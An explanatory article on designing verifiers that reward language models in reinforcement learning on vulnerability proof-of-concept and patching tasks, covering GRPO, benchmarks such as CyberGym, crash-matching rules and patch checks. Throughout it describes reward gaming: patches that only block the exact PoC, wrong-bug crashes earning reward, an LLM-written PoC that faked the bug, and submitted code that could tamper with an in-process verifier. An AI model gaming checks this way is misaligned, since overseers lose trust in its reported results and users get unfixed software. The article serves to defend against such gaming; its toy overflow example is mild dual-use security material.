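# Verifier design for reinforcement learning on software patching

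## Patching and proof-of-concept tasks in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers and AI companies now use it to teach models to trigger known security bugs or repair them. A single training step can involve thousands of attempts, too many for people to grade, so a program called the verifier turns each attempt into a verdict or score for use as reward. The model gets better at producing whatever the verifier accepts, so if the verifier accepts patches that leave the bug in place, the model learns to produce more of them.

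### A bug in a record parser

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. For example, a hypothetical C program reads records from a file. Each record starts with a one-byte name length, followed by the name.

```c
struct record { uint8_t len; char name[32]; };

int parse_record(const uint8_t *in, size_t size, struct record *r)
{
    if (size < 1) return -1;
    r->len = in[0];                    /* length according to the file */
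    memcpy(r->name, in + 1, r->len);   /* no check on that length */
    return 0;
}
```

The structure has room for a 32-byte name, but the program copies as many bytes as the file's first byte specifies, which can be up to 255. A file that begins with the number 200 and continues with 200 letters makes `memcpy` write 168 bytes past the end of `name`, overwriting whatever is next to it in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes can sometimes take over the program. Memory-safety errors like this one make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects.

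The 201-byte file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or short program that triggers a given vulnerability. On an ordinary build, it might crash the program or corrupt memory with no visible sign. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which checks memory accesses at run time, stops the program at an illegal one and prints a report. Here the report would give the error type (a heap buffer overflow, if the calling code had allocated the record on the heap), the size of the illegal write, and the chain of function calls that led to it, with `parse_record` near the top.

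A patch is a change to the source code that should remove the vulnerability. The maintainers of this parser might add one line before the copy:

```c
if (in[0] > sizeof r->name || in[0] > size - 1) return -1;
```

The left-hand comparison rejects a name too long for the structure. The right-hand one rejects a record whose stated length exceeds the bytes in the file, which would otherwise make the program read past the end of its input. A fix like this, sometimes corrected by experts, usually serves as the reference patch against which other fixes are compared. The project will also have existing regression tests, which show whether a patch has broken working behaviour. For example, a record with the name "alice" should still parse. Maintainers often add a new test, the developer's test, with their fix. It checks for the behaviour they intended, perhaps that the parser returns −1 for an oversized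 name instead of silently shortening it.

### What the model sees

In the PoC task, the model receives a description of a bug and must produce an input that triggers it. In CyberGym's main setting, which is typical, the model gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the bug's approximate location, type and cause. Wang and colleagues produced this description by having another language model rephrase the maintainers' commit message. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands and read files over many steps. It submits candidate PoCs through a script, gets back the exit code and the program's output, and tries again. The model does not see the known PoC, the patch or the patched program.

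This is easy for the toy parser, but in a real project the model has to work out how a file can get from the program's entry point to the faulty line and pass every format check on the way. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. They vary how much information they give the model. At Level 0 the model gets only the code and may look for any bug. Level 1 is the main setting, Level 2 adds the chain of calls from the known crash, and Level 3 adds the reference patch and the patched source. Level 3 puts the model in the position of an attacker who studies a newly published fix to attack systems that have not installed it.

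*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a family of large models, describes PoC tasks whose text names the exact error type and the function where the crash must occur. The model also gets the compiled program, which it can run under a debugger to inspect memory. Xiaomi's team writes that CyberGym withholds the compiled program. Wang and colleagues do provide an executable in CyberGym, but it is accessible only through the submission script, so the disagreement is presumably about whether the model can handle the program directly or only send inputs to it.

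In the patch task, the model receives a vulnerable repository, often with a PoC, and must change the code. Tasks differ mainly in how much of the search for the vulnerability has already been done. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, has one setting that gives the location of the vulnerable function and an end-to-end repair setting in which an agent must find it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers discovery, PoC and repair, and offers a separate patch-only benchmark. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) concerns software that contains a language model. Each of its 116 repair tasks includes a written vulnerability statement for the agent, security tests built from the PoC, and tests of ordinary function.

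In a patch task, the reference patch must stay hidden from the model, and normally the developer's test must too. A repository's version history contains the fix unless someone removes it. For its general coding tasks, Xiaomi's team deletes every commit after the starting point, clears build logs and caches that might reveal the answer, and cuts off network access, since its models had been copying fixes from newer releases.

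### How rewards change the model

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given the task and everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including the commands it might run. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. The verifier assigns each rollout a number called the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

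Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn rewards into changes in the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO dispenses with that network. The model attempts the same task *G* times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of rollout *i*, with reward $r_i$, is

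$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of a rollout with positive advantage more probable and that of a rollout with negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model makes eight attempts to patch the parser and the verifier accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

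If the verifier rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if it accepts all eight. GRPO works by contrast between better and worse attempts, and a unanimous group has none. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out exactly for pass/fail rewards. With *k* successes out of *G*, the update points from the failures toward the successes, and its strength scales with

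$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, but 66% when it succeeds 5% of the time, a plausible rate for a hard PoC. On a large set of mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44%.

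To address this, *DAPO* (2025) introduced a filter that discards groups whose attempts all get the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Xiaomi's team applies a similar filter to its groups of sixteen. *Mastermind* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a planning model for vulnerability reproduction, starts each of the eight attempts in a group from a different hint, such as mutating an existing test file, or getting a crash trace first and narrowing the search from there. The hints are meant to produce a variety of ideas, but they probably also lead to more groups with mixed results.

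The division by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies it as a source of bias because it weights tasks differently by difficulty, and the Dr. GRPO variant omits it. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a task with one success in eight influences the model about 66% as much as an evenly split task under standard GRPO, and about 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. The standard version therefore gives more weight to rare successes, which helps only if those successes are real.

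### Verifier errors and the design question

A false accept is a wrong attempt that the verifier rewards, and a false reject is a correct attempt that it fails. Under GRPO, a single error of either kind can matter a lot. If all eight attempts at a hard patch are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a pass/fail group of eight. The model then learns to write the wrong patch from a group that should have provided no training signal. If only one of the eight is correct and the verifier rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the correct attempt.

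Verifiers often combine a primary reward, which decides whether an attempt counts as a success, with auxiliary signals. These may rank, penalise or flag attempts, but they cannot turn a failure into a success. For example, a designer might use the PoC and the regression tests to decide whether a patch passes, and a penalty for needless edits only to rank the passing patches. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends execution as the primary reward for program repair whenever the patch is testable.

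Running the code does not settle everything, though. The table shows what four candidate patches to the parser do with three files.

| Line added before the copy | PoC: claims 200 bytes, has 200 | Regression test: claims 5, has 5 | Truncated file: claims 20, has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (in[0] == 200) return -1;` | returns −1 | parses | reads past the input |
| `return -1;` | returns −1 | returns −1 (broken) | returns −1 |
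| `if (in[0] > 32) return -1;` | returns −1 | parses | reads past the input |
| the reference patch | returns −1 | parses | returns −1 |

A verifier that runs only the PoC and the regression test will reject a patch that refuses every input. It will accept a patch that blocks only the number 200, and also a more reasonable patch that doesn't handle truncated files. Adding the truncated file to the tests catches both, but a model could still pass with a patch that blocks exactly 200 and 20.

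A patch is correct only if it works for every input the program could receive, and a verifier can check only some of them. For a toy parser, one could try all 256 length values against files of every relevant size, but this is impractical for CyberGym's projects, which have thousands of files and millions of lines. Testing more inputs would not always show whether a patch is correct, either. A patch that safely shortens an oversized name to 32 bytes causes no memory error on any file, but whether it is correct depends on what the maintainers wanted. The designer has to decide which inputs to run and what result to require from each, knowing that training will push the model toward any patch that passes. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists weak test suites among the recurring risks in how researchers evaluate repair systems, even before any training.

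The PoC task is narrower than patching because it only requires showing that one particular input triggers one particular bug. A verifier can test this by running the program on that input. The difficulty is telling the intended bug from the other crashes a large C program may contain.

### Where training tasks come from

An executable task needs a vulnerable version of the program that still builds, an input that triggers the bug and, for most verifiers, a fix. Public records rarely include all of these.

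OSS-Fuzz, a service Google has run since 2016, comes closest. It runs open-source programs on random inputs (fuzzing) and catches the crashes with sanitizers. Wang and colleagues report that it has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. For each one, OSS-Fuzz stores a PoC and keeps checking whether the bug is still there. These checks narrow the fix down to a day's commits, and a binary search with the PoC finds the first commit at which the crash disappears.

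Old software, however, often fails to build. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the historical versions in its comparison failed to build, partly because the libraries they depended on had changed. By repairing the build process, the ARVO system made 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 projects reproducible again, 81% of those attempted. CyberGym takes 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks from this collection. Mei and colleagues also found wrong data, such as a wrong crash or a wrong fix, in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records, and more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but nobody had repaired. By their estimate, 89.4% of the fixes their own system locates are correct. Any verifier that treats the "fixed" version as correct will have these errors too.

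CVE records, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, cover many more kinds of software and bug. They are meant to help administrators decide what to update, so they typically lack a triggering input, a working build and a confirmed fix. Reconstructing these by hand is slow. Mei and colleagues cite a project that spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities. Researchers have begun to automate this work, and *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned more than 1,000 CVEs into executable tasks. Fine-tuning on recorded attempts at such tasks raised an open model, Qwen3-32B, from 5.29% to 35.79% on a benchmark of recent CVEs, though the model learned by imitating the recordings, not through RL. *CyberFactory* (2026) uses a similar conversion for both PoC and patch tasks, also to train an open-weight model.

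A fix commit provides only the code before and after a repair. Several well-known datasets consist of fix commits with no means of building the program, and their labels are often wrong. Mei and colleagues cite a manual check that found 60% of labels correct in DiverseVul, 51.7% in CVEfixes and 25% in Big-Vul. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) applies RL to this type of data and describes the lack of builds and tests as the obstacle to execution-based rewards.

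Companies now include such tasks in the training of very large models. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, on a mixture of RL tasks that includes reproducing OSS-Fuzz bugs. Each RL step covers 1,568 tasks with sixteen rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts. Xiaomi has released roughly 1,000 of its PoC tasks with their verifier. In the company's own trial, RL on the released tasks raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on an internal PoC benchmark from 31.3 to 47.0. The benchmark's tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the gain is little evidence of how the model would perform on other security work.

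## Checking that a proof of concept triggers the intended bug

The simplest reward for the PoC task would accept any input that makes the sanitizer stop the program, but in a large C or C++ project, such an input would often trigger the wrong bug. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that these projects have dozens of reachable crashes, while each task targets one. Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they tested models on CyberGym. The models were asked to reproduce particular bugs, but 759 of their PoCs still crashed the program after the maintainers had fixed the target bug.

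In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk on training environments, Brumley (2026) says that if every crash earns the same reward, a model can collect it repeatedly with the easiest bug and never learn to find the others. Choosing cleaner programs doesn't solve this. Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, reports that half of the hand-built programs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems, had vulnerabilities the organisers didn't know about. He says the contest cost $60 million to design.

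The verifier therefore has to identify which bug caused a crash. CyberGym and Xiaomi use different methods for this, which produce different errors.

### Running the vulnerable and the patched build

CyberGym's verifier keeps two sanitizer builds of the program, one from just before the official fix and one from just after. It runs the submitted PoC on both and accepts it if the first build crashes and the second doesn't. It doesn't check the contents of the sanitizer report. If the fix is the only difference between the builds, a crash that occurs only in the first must come from the bug that the fix repaired.

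This reasoning holds only if the fix is complete. Otherwise, a correct PoC can crash both builds and be rejected. To find such cases, Wang and colleagues compared the sanitizer reports of PoCs that crashed the patched build with the report of the original bug, and inspected the close matches by hand. They found 18 incomplete fixes and replaced each patched build with the first version that fully repaired the bug. This removes those false rejections, but a later version probably contains more unrelated changes.

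*Mastermind* reports three more tasks in which CyberGym's known PoC crashed both builds. It isn't clear why, since Wang and colleagues had rerun the known PoCs on both builds before releasing the benchmark. *Mastermind* suggests that the fix may not isolate the described bug.

Unrelated changes cause the opposite error. If the patched build includes a change that removes some other crash, the verifier accepts a PoC for the wrong bug. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, tried to measure how often CyberGym accepts a wrong PoC for any reason. They took one complete run of the model GLM-5.3 on CyberGym's main setting, in which 1,286 PoCs passed, and checked each PoC by running it, comparing crash signatures, and reviewing the root cause with help from a language model. They judged that 89 of the 1,286 triggered something other than the target bug and that they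 had insufficient evidence for 10 more. Counting only PoCs confirmed to trigger the target bug lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

Many of these errors come from the tasks themselves. Ding and Wu took the bug in the original crash report as the target and found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In the tasks where they found no inconsistency, 3.7% of passes hit the wrong bug. The rate works out to 21% for the 234 passes in tasks with inconsistent materials. Wang and colleagues had reported 96% precision in a human check of 300 tasks, but they checked whether the description was informative enough, and an informative description can still describe a different bug from the one in the crash report. The count of 89 false accepts is an estimate because a language model helped with the root-cause review. The number of correct PoCs that CyberGym rejects remains unknown.

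### Matching the sanitizer report

Xiaomi's verifier uses only the vulnerable build. For the record parser, a shortened sanitizer report from the known PoC would look like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 200
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 parse_record    records.c:7
    #2 load_file       records.c:41
```

The verifier extracts the vulnerability type (`heap-buffer-overflow`) and the function in the topmost stack frame that belongs to the project (`parse_record`) from the report. It skips frame 0 because that frame is the sanitizer's version of a standard library function. When the model submits a PoC, the verifier runs it, extracts the type and function from the new report, and accepts the PoC if both match.

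*MiMo-V2.6* derives the task description from the same report, so the description gives the model the exact type and function the verifier will check for. It criticizes CyberGym's descriptions as often too broad or wrong. Xiaomi used its own method to correct CyberGym environments it considered flawed before evaluating its models, so its CyberGym scores may not be comparable with those of other companies.

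The two rules give different results when the fix is flawed. Suppose the program containing the record parser has a second bug, a use-after-free (a read of memory the program has already released) in the function `close_file`.

| Submitted file | Vulnerable build | Patched build | CyberGym's rule | Xiaomi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The known 201-byte file | overflow in `parse_record` | no crash | accepts | accepts |
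| A file that triggers the other bug | use-after-free in `close_file` | same crash | rejects | rejects |
| A truncated record, where the official fix only refuses names over 32 bytes | overflow in `parse_record` | same crash | rejects a correct PoC | accepts |
| The file for the other bug, where an unrelated commit has rewritten `close_file` | use-after-free in `close_file` | no crash | accepts a wrong PoC | rejects |

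Xiaomi's rule gets all four right, but these are the cases its team uses to argue against CyberGym's rule. The result in the third row depends on what counts as one bug. The truncated record makes the program read past the end of a buffer, while the known PoC makes it write past the end of one. AddressSanitizer reports both as heap buffer overflows, and both come from the missing length check. If the maintainers had treated them as separate bugs, Xiaomi's rule would have accepted a PoC for the wrong bug.

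Xiaomi's rule can reject a valid PoC because a program often crashes somewhere other than where the mistake is. Suppose `parse_record` and `parse_comment` both get lengths from a helper function, `read_length`. A missing check in the helper could then cause an overflow in either function. A PoC that crashes in `parse_comment` triggers the same bug, and the same fix stops the crash, so CyberGym's rule accepts it, but Xiaomi's rule rejects it. The task told the model to crash `parse_record`, so the rule arguably doesn't mislead the model, but the training would still discourage a valid way of reproducing the bug.

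Naming the function also makes the task easier. Brumley objects to such hints because they remove much of the work of finding the bug. Once the model knows the function, it has much less code to search, and the relevant code may fit in its context window.

Different bugs can also crash in the same place. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for tools that fuzz device firmware, describes a case where separate bugs corrupt the same data and the program crashes later, when one function uses it. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) shows two crash reports from different bugs that have the same exception and top frame, and can be told apart only by the calls further down the stack. A long parsing function in C may well contain several overflows, and Xiaomi's rule would treat them all as the intended bug. *MiMo-V2.6* supports the rule with examples but gives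 no measured error rate, so it is hard to know whether the rule makes fewer mistakes than CyberGym's.

A verifier can also require both conditions. *CyberBinGym* (2026), which gives agents compiled programs without source code, accepts a PoC only if it produces the expected sanitizer failure in the vulnerable build and no failure in the patched one. In the table, this combined rule would accept only the known file, which removes the false accept in the last row but keeps the false reject in the third. It makes most sense when the designer trusts the fix. If the fix is doubtful, a good place to start checking by hand is the cases where the two individual rules disagree.

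### Why Xiaomi doesn't use a language model here

*MiMo-V2.6* rejects using an LLM judge to decide whether two crashes have the same cause when rewarding a proof of concept (PoC), because the judge gave different verdicts on the same PoC in different runs. A judge could in principle work this out from both crash reports and the source code, but the result is used directly as reward, so *MiMo-V2.6* calls for a check that is "accurate, deterministic, and cheap".

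Inconsistent verdicts are particularly harmful under GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group. Suppose all sixteen rollouts in a group submit the same wrong PoC, and a judge accepts that PoC one time in ten. The judge then has an 81% chance of accepting some and rejecting others. When that happens, the model learns to prefer some of these rollouts over the rest, although they all submitted the same file. A deterministic rule would give all sixteen the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from this group even if the verdict were wrong.

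The compute needed for each check matters because training runs so many of them. Security tasks make up 4% of Xiaomi's RL mixture, or roughly 1,000 rollouts per training step. Comparing two strings adds almost no compute beyond running the PoC, whereas a judge that investigates root causes would have to read code for each rollout. Ding and Wu could use a language model for their root-cause review because they reviewed only the final PoCs from a single benchmark run and didn't use the verdicts for training.

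Although string matching is deterministic, the crash can vary between runs. *FirmReBugger* describes a bug that produces different call stacks depending on when an interrupt arrives. To catch such cases, a designer would need to rerun the known PoC several times and drop the task if the report changes.

### Vulnerabilities that do not crash

Sanitizers mostly catch memory errors and undefined behaviour. A web application that lets a stranger delete someone else's data doesn't crash, so a sanitizer reports nothing. Such bugs are a large share of public vulnerabilities. In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) collected 841 CVEs from a single year, all with available source code. Memory-safety bugs made up 3% of them, injection bugs 29%, and authorization and authentication bugs 11%.

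CVE-Genie is a system of language-model agents that takes a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and then writes a verifier for the exploit. The verifier is a Python script that sets up the test conditions, runs the exploit unmodified and looks for evidence specific to that CVE. If it finds the evidence, it prints a secret string called a flag, a convention borrowed from hacking competitions.

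For example, one CVE concerns a missing authorization check in lunary, a web application. The verifier inserts a dataset with a known identifier into the application's database. The exploit then runs without logging in, and the verifier checks whether the dataset is gone. A missing dataset is evidence that the exploit triggered the bug, as a sanitizer report is for a memory error.

These verifiers can be weak. One CVE in sqlparse, a Python library, causes uncontrolled recursion, which Python reports as a `RecursionError`. CVE-Genie's first verifier accepted any exploit that printed the word "RecursionError" and exited with an error, so a script that did nothing else would have passed. After criticism from a second language model, the agent rewrote the verifier to check that the installed version was vulnerable, catch the exception itself, and confirm that it came from sqlparse's own code.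 Like Xiaomi's rule, the new verifier requires a particular type of error and a particular location.

The improved script would still need changes before being used as a reward. It runs the exploit inside the verifier's process, where the submitted code could read the flag or change the check. This is less of a risk for CVE-Genie because its agents write the exploit before the verifier exists. But a model in training would have thousands of attempts to find the weakness, so the exploit and the verifier should run separately.

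CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of the 841 CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 each. Ullah and colleagues checked 50 of the successes by hand and found them all correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. They also checked 50 reported failures and found 12 correct exploits that the system had rejected, mostly for lack of evidence in the agents' logs. If that sample is representative, roughly 100 of the 413 failures were false rejects. Rejecting some correct exploits to avoid accepting wrong ones is a good tradeoff when building a set of training tasks, because a rejected CVE only makes the set smaller, while a bad verifier would give wrong rewards throughout training.

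CVE-Genie's use of language models as critics is compatible with Xiaomi's objection because the critics examine the verifier when the task is built. The finished script can grade any number of attempts without calling a language model again, and a person can read and correct it. The critics seem to help. In a test on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, removing them cut the successes to 8 and increased false reproductions by 47%.

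For some bugs, even a custom script has no clear sign of a successful exploit to check. Denial-of-service bugs make a program slow or memory-hungry, and CVE-Genie's verifiers for them sometimes relied on thresholds, such as three seconds of running time or 300 MB of memory. Ullah and colleagues warn that the same exploit might pass on one machine and fail on another. During training, a busy server could therefore change the reward. Counting executed instructions, or comparing running time with that of the patched version on the same machine, would probably be more stable.

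Running a PoC on the patched version also helps when the PoC is a script instead of an input file, because a script can cause the expected signal by itself. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of PoCs written by language models and agents, describes such a script for a bug in the cryptography library OpenSSL. It passed an empty argument to a library function, which crashes any version of OpenSSL, and contained the comment "simulate vulnerability". The patched version crashed too, which exposed the problem. Of 30 PoCs for which the study reached a verdict, 20 still produced their signal on the supposedly patched build. Some of those builds came from outdated packages that had never received the fix, so not all 20 PoCs were bad.

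A planted secret is a more general check. The designer puts a random string where only a successful attacker could read it, and the model has to submit the string. *CyberBinGym* uses this to test exploitation separately from its crash check. A correct string proves only that the model obtained it, so *CyberBinGym* also audits the record of the agent's actions. The string should be different for every rollout, or the model could memorise it.

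Designers can also write one check for a whole class of vulnerability. *Peer Pressure* (2026) starts each application in an isolated container and runs an exploit for the relevant class. A working exploit is good evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one is weaker evidence of safety. That limitation matters more when judging code changes than when judging PoCs. Reviewers manually checked 60 changes that had passed all the probes and thought two had arguably weakened security, both in ways the probes didn't cover.

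### Partial credit

If every attempt in a group fails on a hard PoC task, a pass/fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *Mastermind* gives its planning model partial credit for eight milestones. It judges the early ones from the agent's actions and the later ones from CyberGym's output. To reduce large gaps between scores, it takes the logarithm of one plus the number of points.

| Milestone | Points | After the logarithm |
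|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Located the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Built a PoC file | 1.5 | 0.916 |
| Submitted it | 2.5 | 1.253 |
| Server accepted the file | 4 | 1.609 |
| Target ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.872 |
| Wrong crash | 8 | 2.197 |
| Intended bug | 12 | 2.565 |

*Mastermind* describes its points as keeping full success dominant, since the last step is worth 4 of the 12. Taking the logarithm of the points largely removes that dominance. A wrong crash earns 86% of the reward for the intended bug, and moving from the wrong crash to the right one adds less reward (0.37) than moving from locating the code to building a file (0.51).

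GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose one of eight attempts triggers the intended bug, three cause a wrong crash and four submit files that the server accepts but that cause no crash. Ignoring *Mastermind*'s small adjustments for length and timeouts, the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.72, each wrong crash +0.69 and each of the others −0.95. Training therefore encourages the wrong crashes even though the group contains a correct PoC. Under a pass/fail reward, each wrong crash would get −0.38. If one attempt causes a wrong crash and the other seven cause none, that attempt gets +2.65, the same as a lone correct PoC would get under pass/fail.

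The results don't show the planner learning to stop at wrong crashes. Across three models that executed the plans, with 200 test tasks each, training the planner raised full reproductions from 352 to 431 and reduced tasks ending in a wrong crash from 62 to 35. With the executor used during training, however, wrong crashes rose from 11 to 12. The ablations remove the trained planner or the stored experience but don't vary the reward, so it is hard to say whether the milestones helped more than a pass/fail reward would have.

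Partial credit seems safest when each milestone is a necessary step toward triggering the intended bug. A PoC usually has to reach the vulnerable function, which a verifier can check by recording which code the PoC executes, but it doesn't usually have to crash somewhere else first. *Mastermind*'s analysis of its failures includes tasks where all eight attempts crashed both builds and none got any further.

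### Separate discoveries and levels of impact

All these rules require the designer to know in advance which bug the model should find. CyberGym's models produced 759 PoCs that crashed patched programs. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest versions, and Wang and colleagues traced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such PoCs fail under CyberGym's rule, which is right for a reproduction task, but a designer training a model to audit software would want to reward them.

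Brumley proposes asking the model to find as many vulnerabilities in a program as it can. The verifier runs every submitted PoC, groups those that trigger the same bug, and adds any new bugs to the list of known ones. It then scores recall (the share of listed bugs that the model found) and precision (the share of submissions that were valid). Suppose the list has bugs A, B and C, and the model submits five PoCs: two for A, one for B, one for a new bug D, and one that does nothing. The list grows to four bugs, so recall is 3/4. Precision is 4/5 if duplicates count as valid. Brumley describes multiplying recall and precision, which would give 0.6, but doesn't specify a full formula. Under GRPO, the verifier should finish updating the list before it scores a group of rollouts. Otherwise, two rollouts that found the same bugs could get different rewards.

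The hard part is grouping crashes by the bug that caused them. Brumley's verifier does this with stack traces, a common approach in fuzzing that has well-known errors. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives an example in which two functions call the same faulty code. Comparing the top three stack frames correctly finds one bug, but comparing the top five finds two because the traces then include the different callers. On a real program, cxxfilt, this kind of grouping overcounted bugs by a factor of about a hundred. *GPTrace* (2025) reports the same problem for bugs that a program can reach by many paths. In training, a model could exploit this by triggering the same bug through different callers and submitting each crash separately. Comparing fewer frames makes this harder, but also merges more distinct bugs.

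Verifiers may also need to determine how serious a demonstrated attack is. A crash shows that something is wrong with a program, but not that an attacker could read its data or take it over. Brumley argues that each level of severity needs its own evidence: a crash for discovering a bug, a captured flag for access to protected data, and something like starting an outside program for full control. ExploitBench, a benchmark he presented in a talk, divides this range into 16 capabilities and tests models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

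The levels separated the models much more than the crash check alone did. According to the talk, Gemini and Kimi triggered about half of the vulnerabilities and achieved full control with none, while Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 and achieved full control with 30. The talk also reports that GPT-5.5 achieved full control in 68% of cases, but Brumley's companion article from May reports full control with only two vulnerabilities. Nothing published explains the difference.

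## Checking that a patch removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working

Test runs cannot prove a patch correct for every input, so verifiers combine several checks to catch wrong patches that any single check would miss.

### Seven checks and five patches

| Check | Question it answers | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched program still compile? | The project's build setup |
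| Original PoC | Does the known input still trigger the bug? | The PoC and a sanitizer build |
| PoC variants | Do related inputs still trigger it? | Fuzzing, and a trusted fix to sort the results |
| Regression tests | Does the behaviour the project already tests still work? | The existing test suite |
| Developer's test | Does the program behave near the bug as the maintainers intended? | A test from the fix commit |
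| Sanitizer on benign inputs | Does the patch cause memory errors on inputs that were harmless before? | A collection of harmless inputs |
| Output comparison | Does the program give the same results as it does with the reference patch? | The same inputs and the reference patch |

Output comparison is a differential test, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results.

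Here are five possible patches for the record parser from the first section. The second replaces the original copy, and the other four go before it.

```c
/* root-cause fix */
if (in[0] > sizeof r->name || in[0] > size - 1) return -1;

/* guard at the crash site */
memcpy(r->name, in + 1, sizeof r->name);

/* rejection of the exact PoC */
if (size == 201 && in[0] == 200) return -1;

/* removal of the feature */
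return -1;

/* fix that rejects valid input */
if (in[0] >= sizeof r->name || in[0] > size - 1) return -1;
```

Suppose the regression test loads the name "alice" on a build without a sanitizer. The developer's test sends a 33-byte name and checks that the parser returns −1. The PoC variants include a file that states a name length of 150 bytes and contains all 150, and a truncated file that states a length of 20 but contains only 3. The benign inputs are valid records with names of 1 to 32 bytes, and the program prints each name up to its stated length. All five patches compile.

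| Patch | Original PoC | PoC variants | Regression test | Developer's test | Sanitizer on benign inputs | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause fix | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Guard at the crash site | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Rejection of the exact PoC | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Removal of the feature | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
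| Fix that rejects valid input | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

A verifier that runs only the PoC accepts all five. Adding the regression test removes only the patch that disables the parser.

With the guard at the crash site, the program always copies 32 bytes, so the copy can't overflow `name`. But the file containing "alice" has only five bytes after the length, so the copy reads 27 bytes past the end of the data. This usually does no visible harm on an ordinary build, so the regression test passes, but the sanitizer check fails because it detects the out-of-bounds read.

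The patch that disables the parser passes the developer's test, because a function that rejects every record also rejects a 33-byte name. The last patch has an off-by-one error and rejects a 32-byte name that would have fit. Only output comparison catches this error, and only because the benign inputs happen to include a 32-byte name.

### When the program crashes far from the mistake

In the parser, the crash and the missing check are in the same place, but in real programs they are often far apart. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language.

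mruby compiles a Ruby program to bytecode and then runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

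The bug was in the compiler's handling of certain assignments with a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two places, so the compiler has to start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler set the limit to 13, but a later line compared the number of ordinary arguments with 14. An assignment with 13 ordinary arguments therefore reached the virtual machine unpacked. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments in total, so it used an ordinary value as a pointer to an array. The sanitizer reported an out-of-bounds read.

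The compiler had already finished when the program crashed, so the crash stack (the chain of function calls in the sanitizer report) contained only virtual machine functions. The maintainers fixed the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the crash point in the virtual machine that the value was an array, which stopped the PoC.

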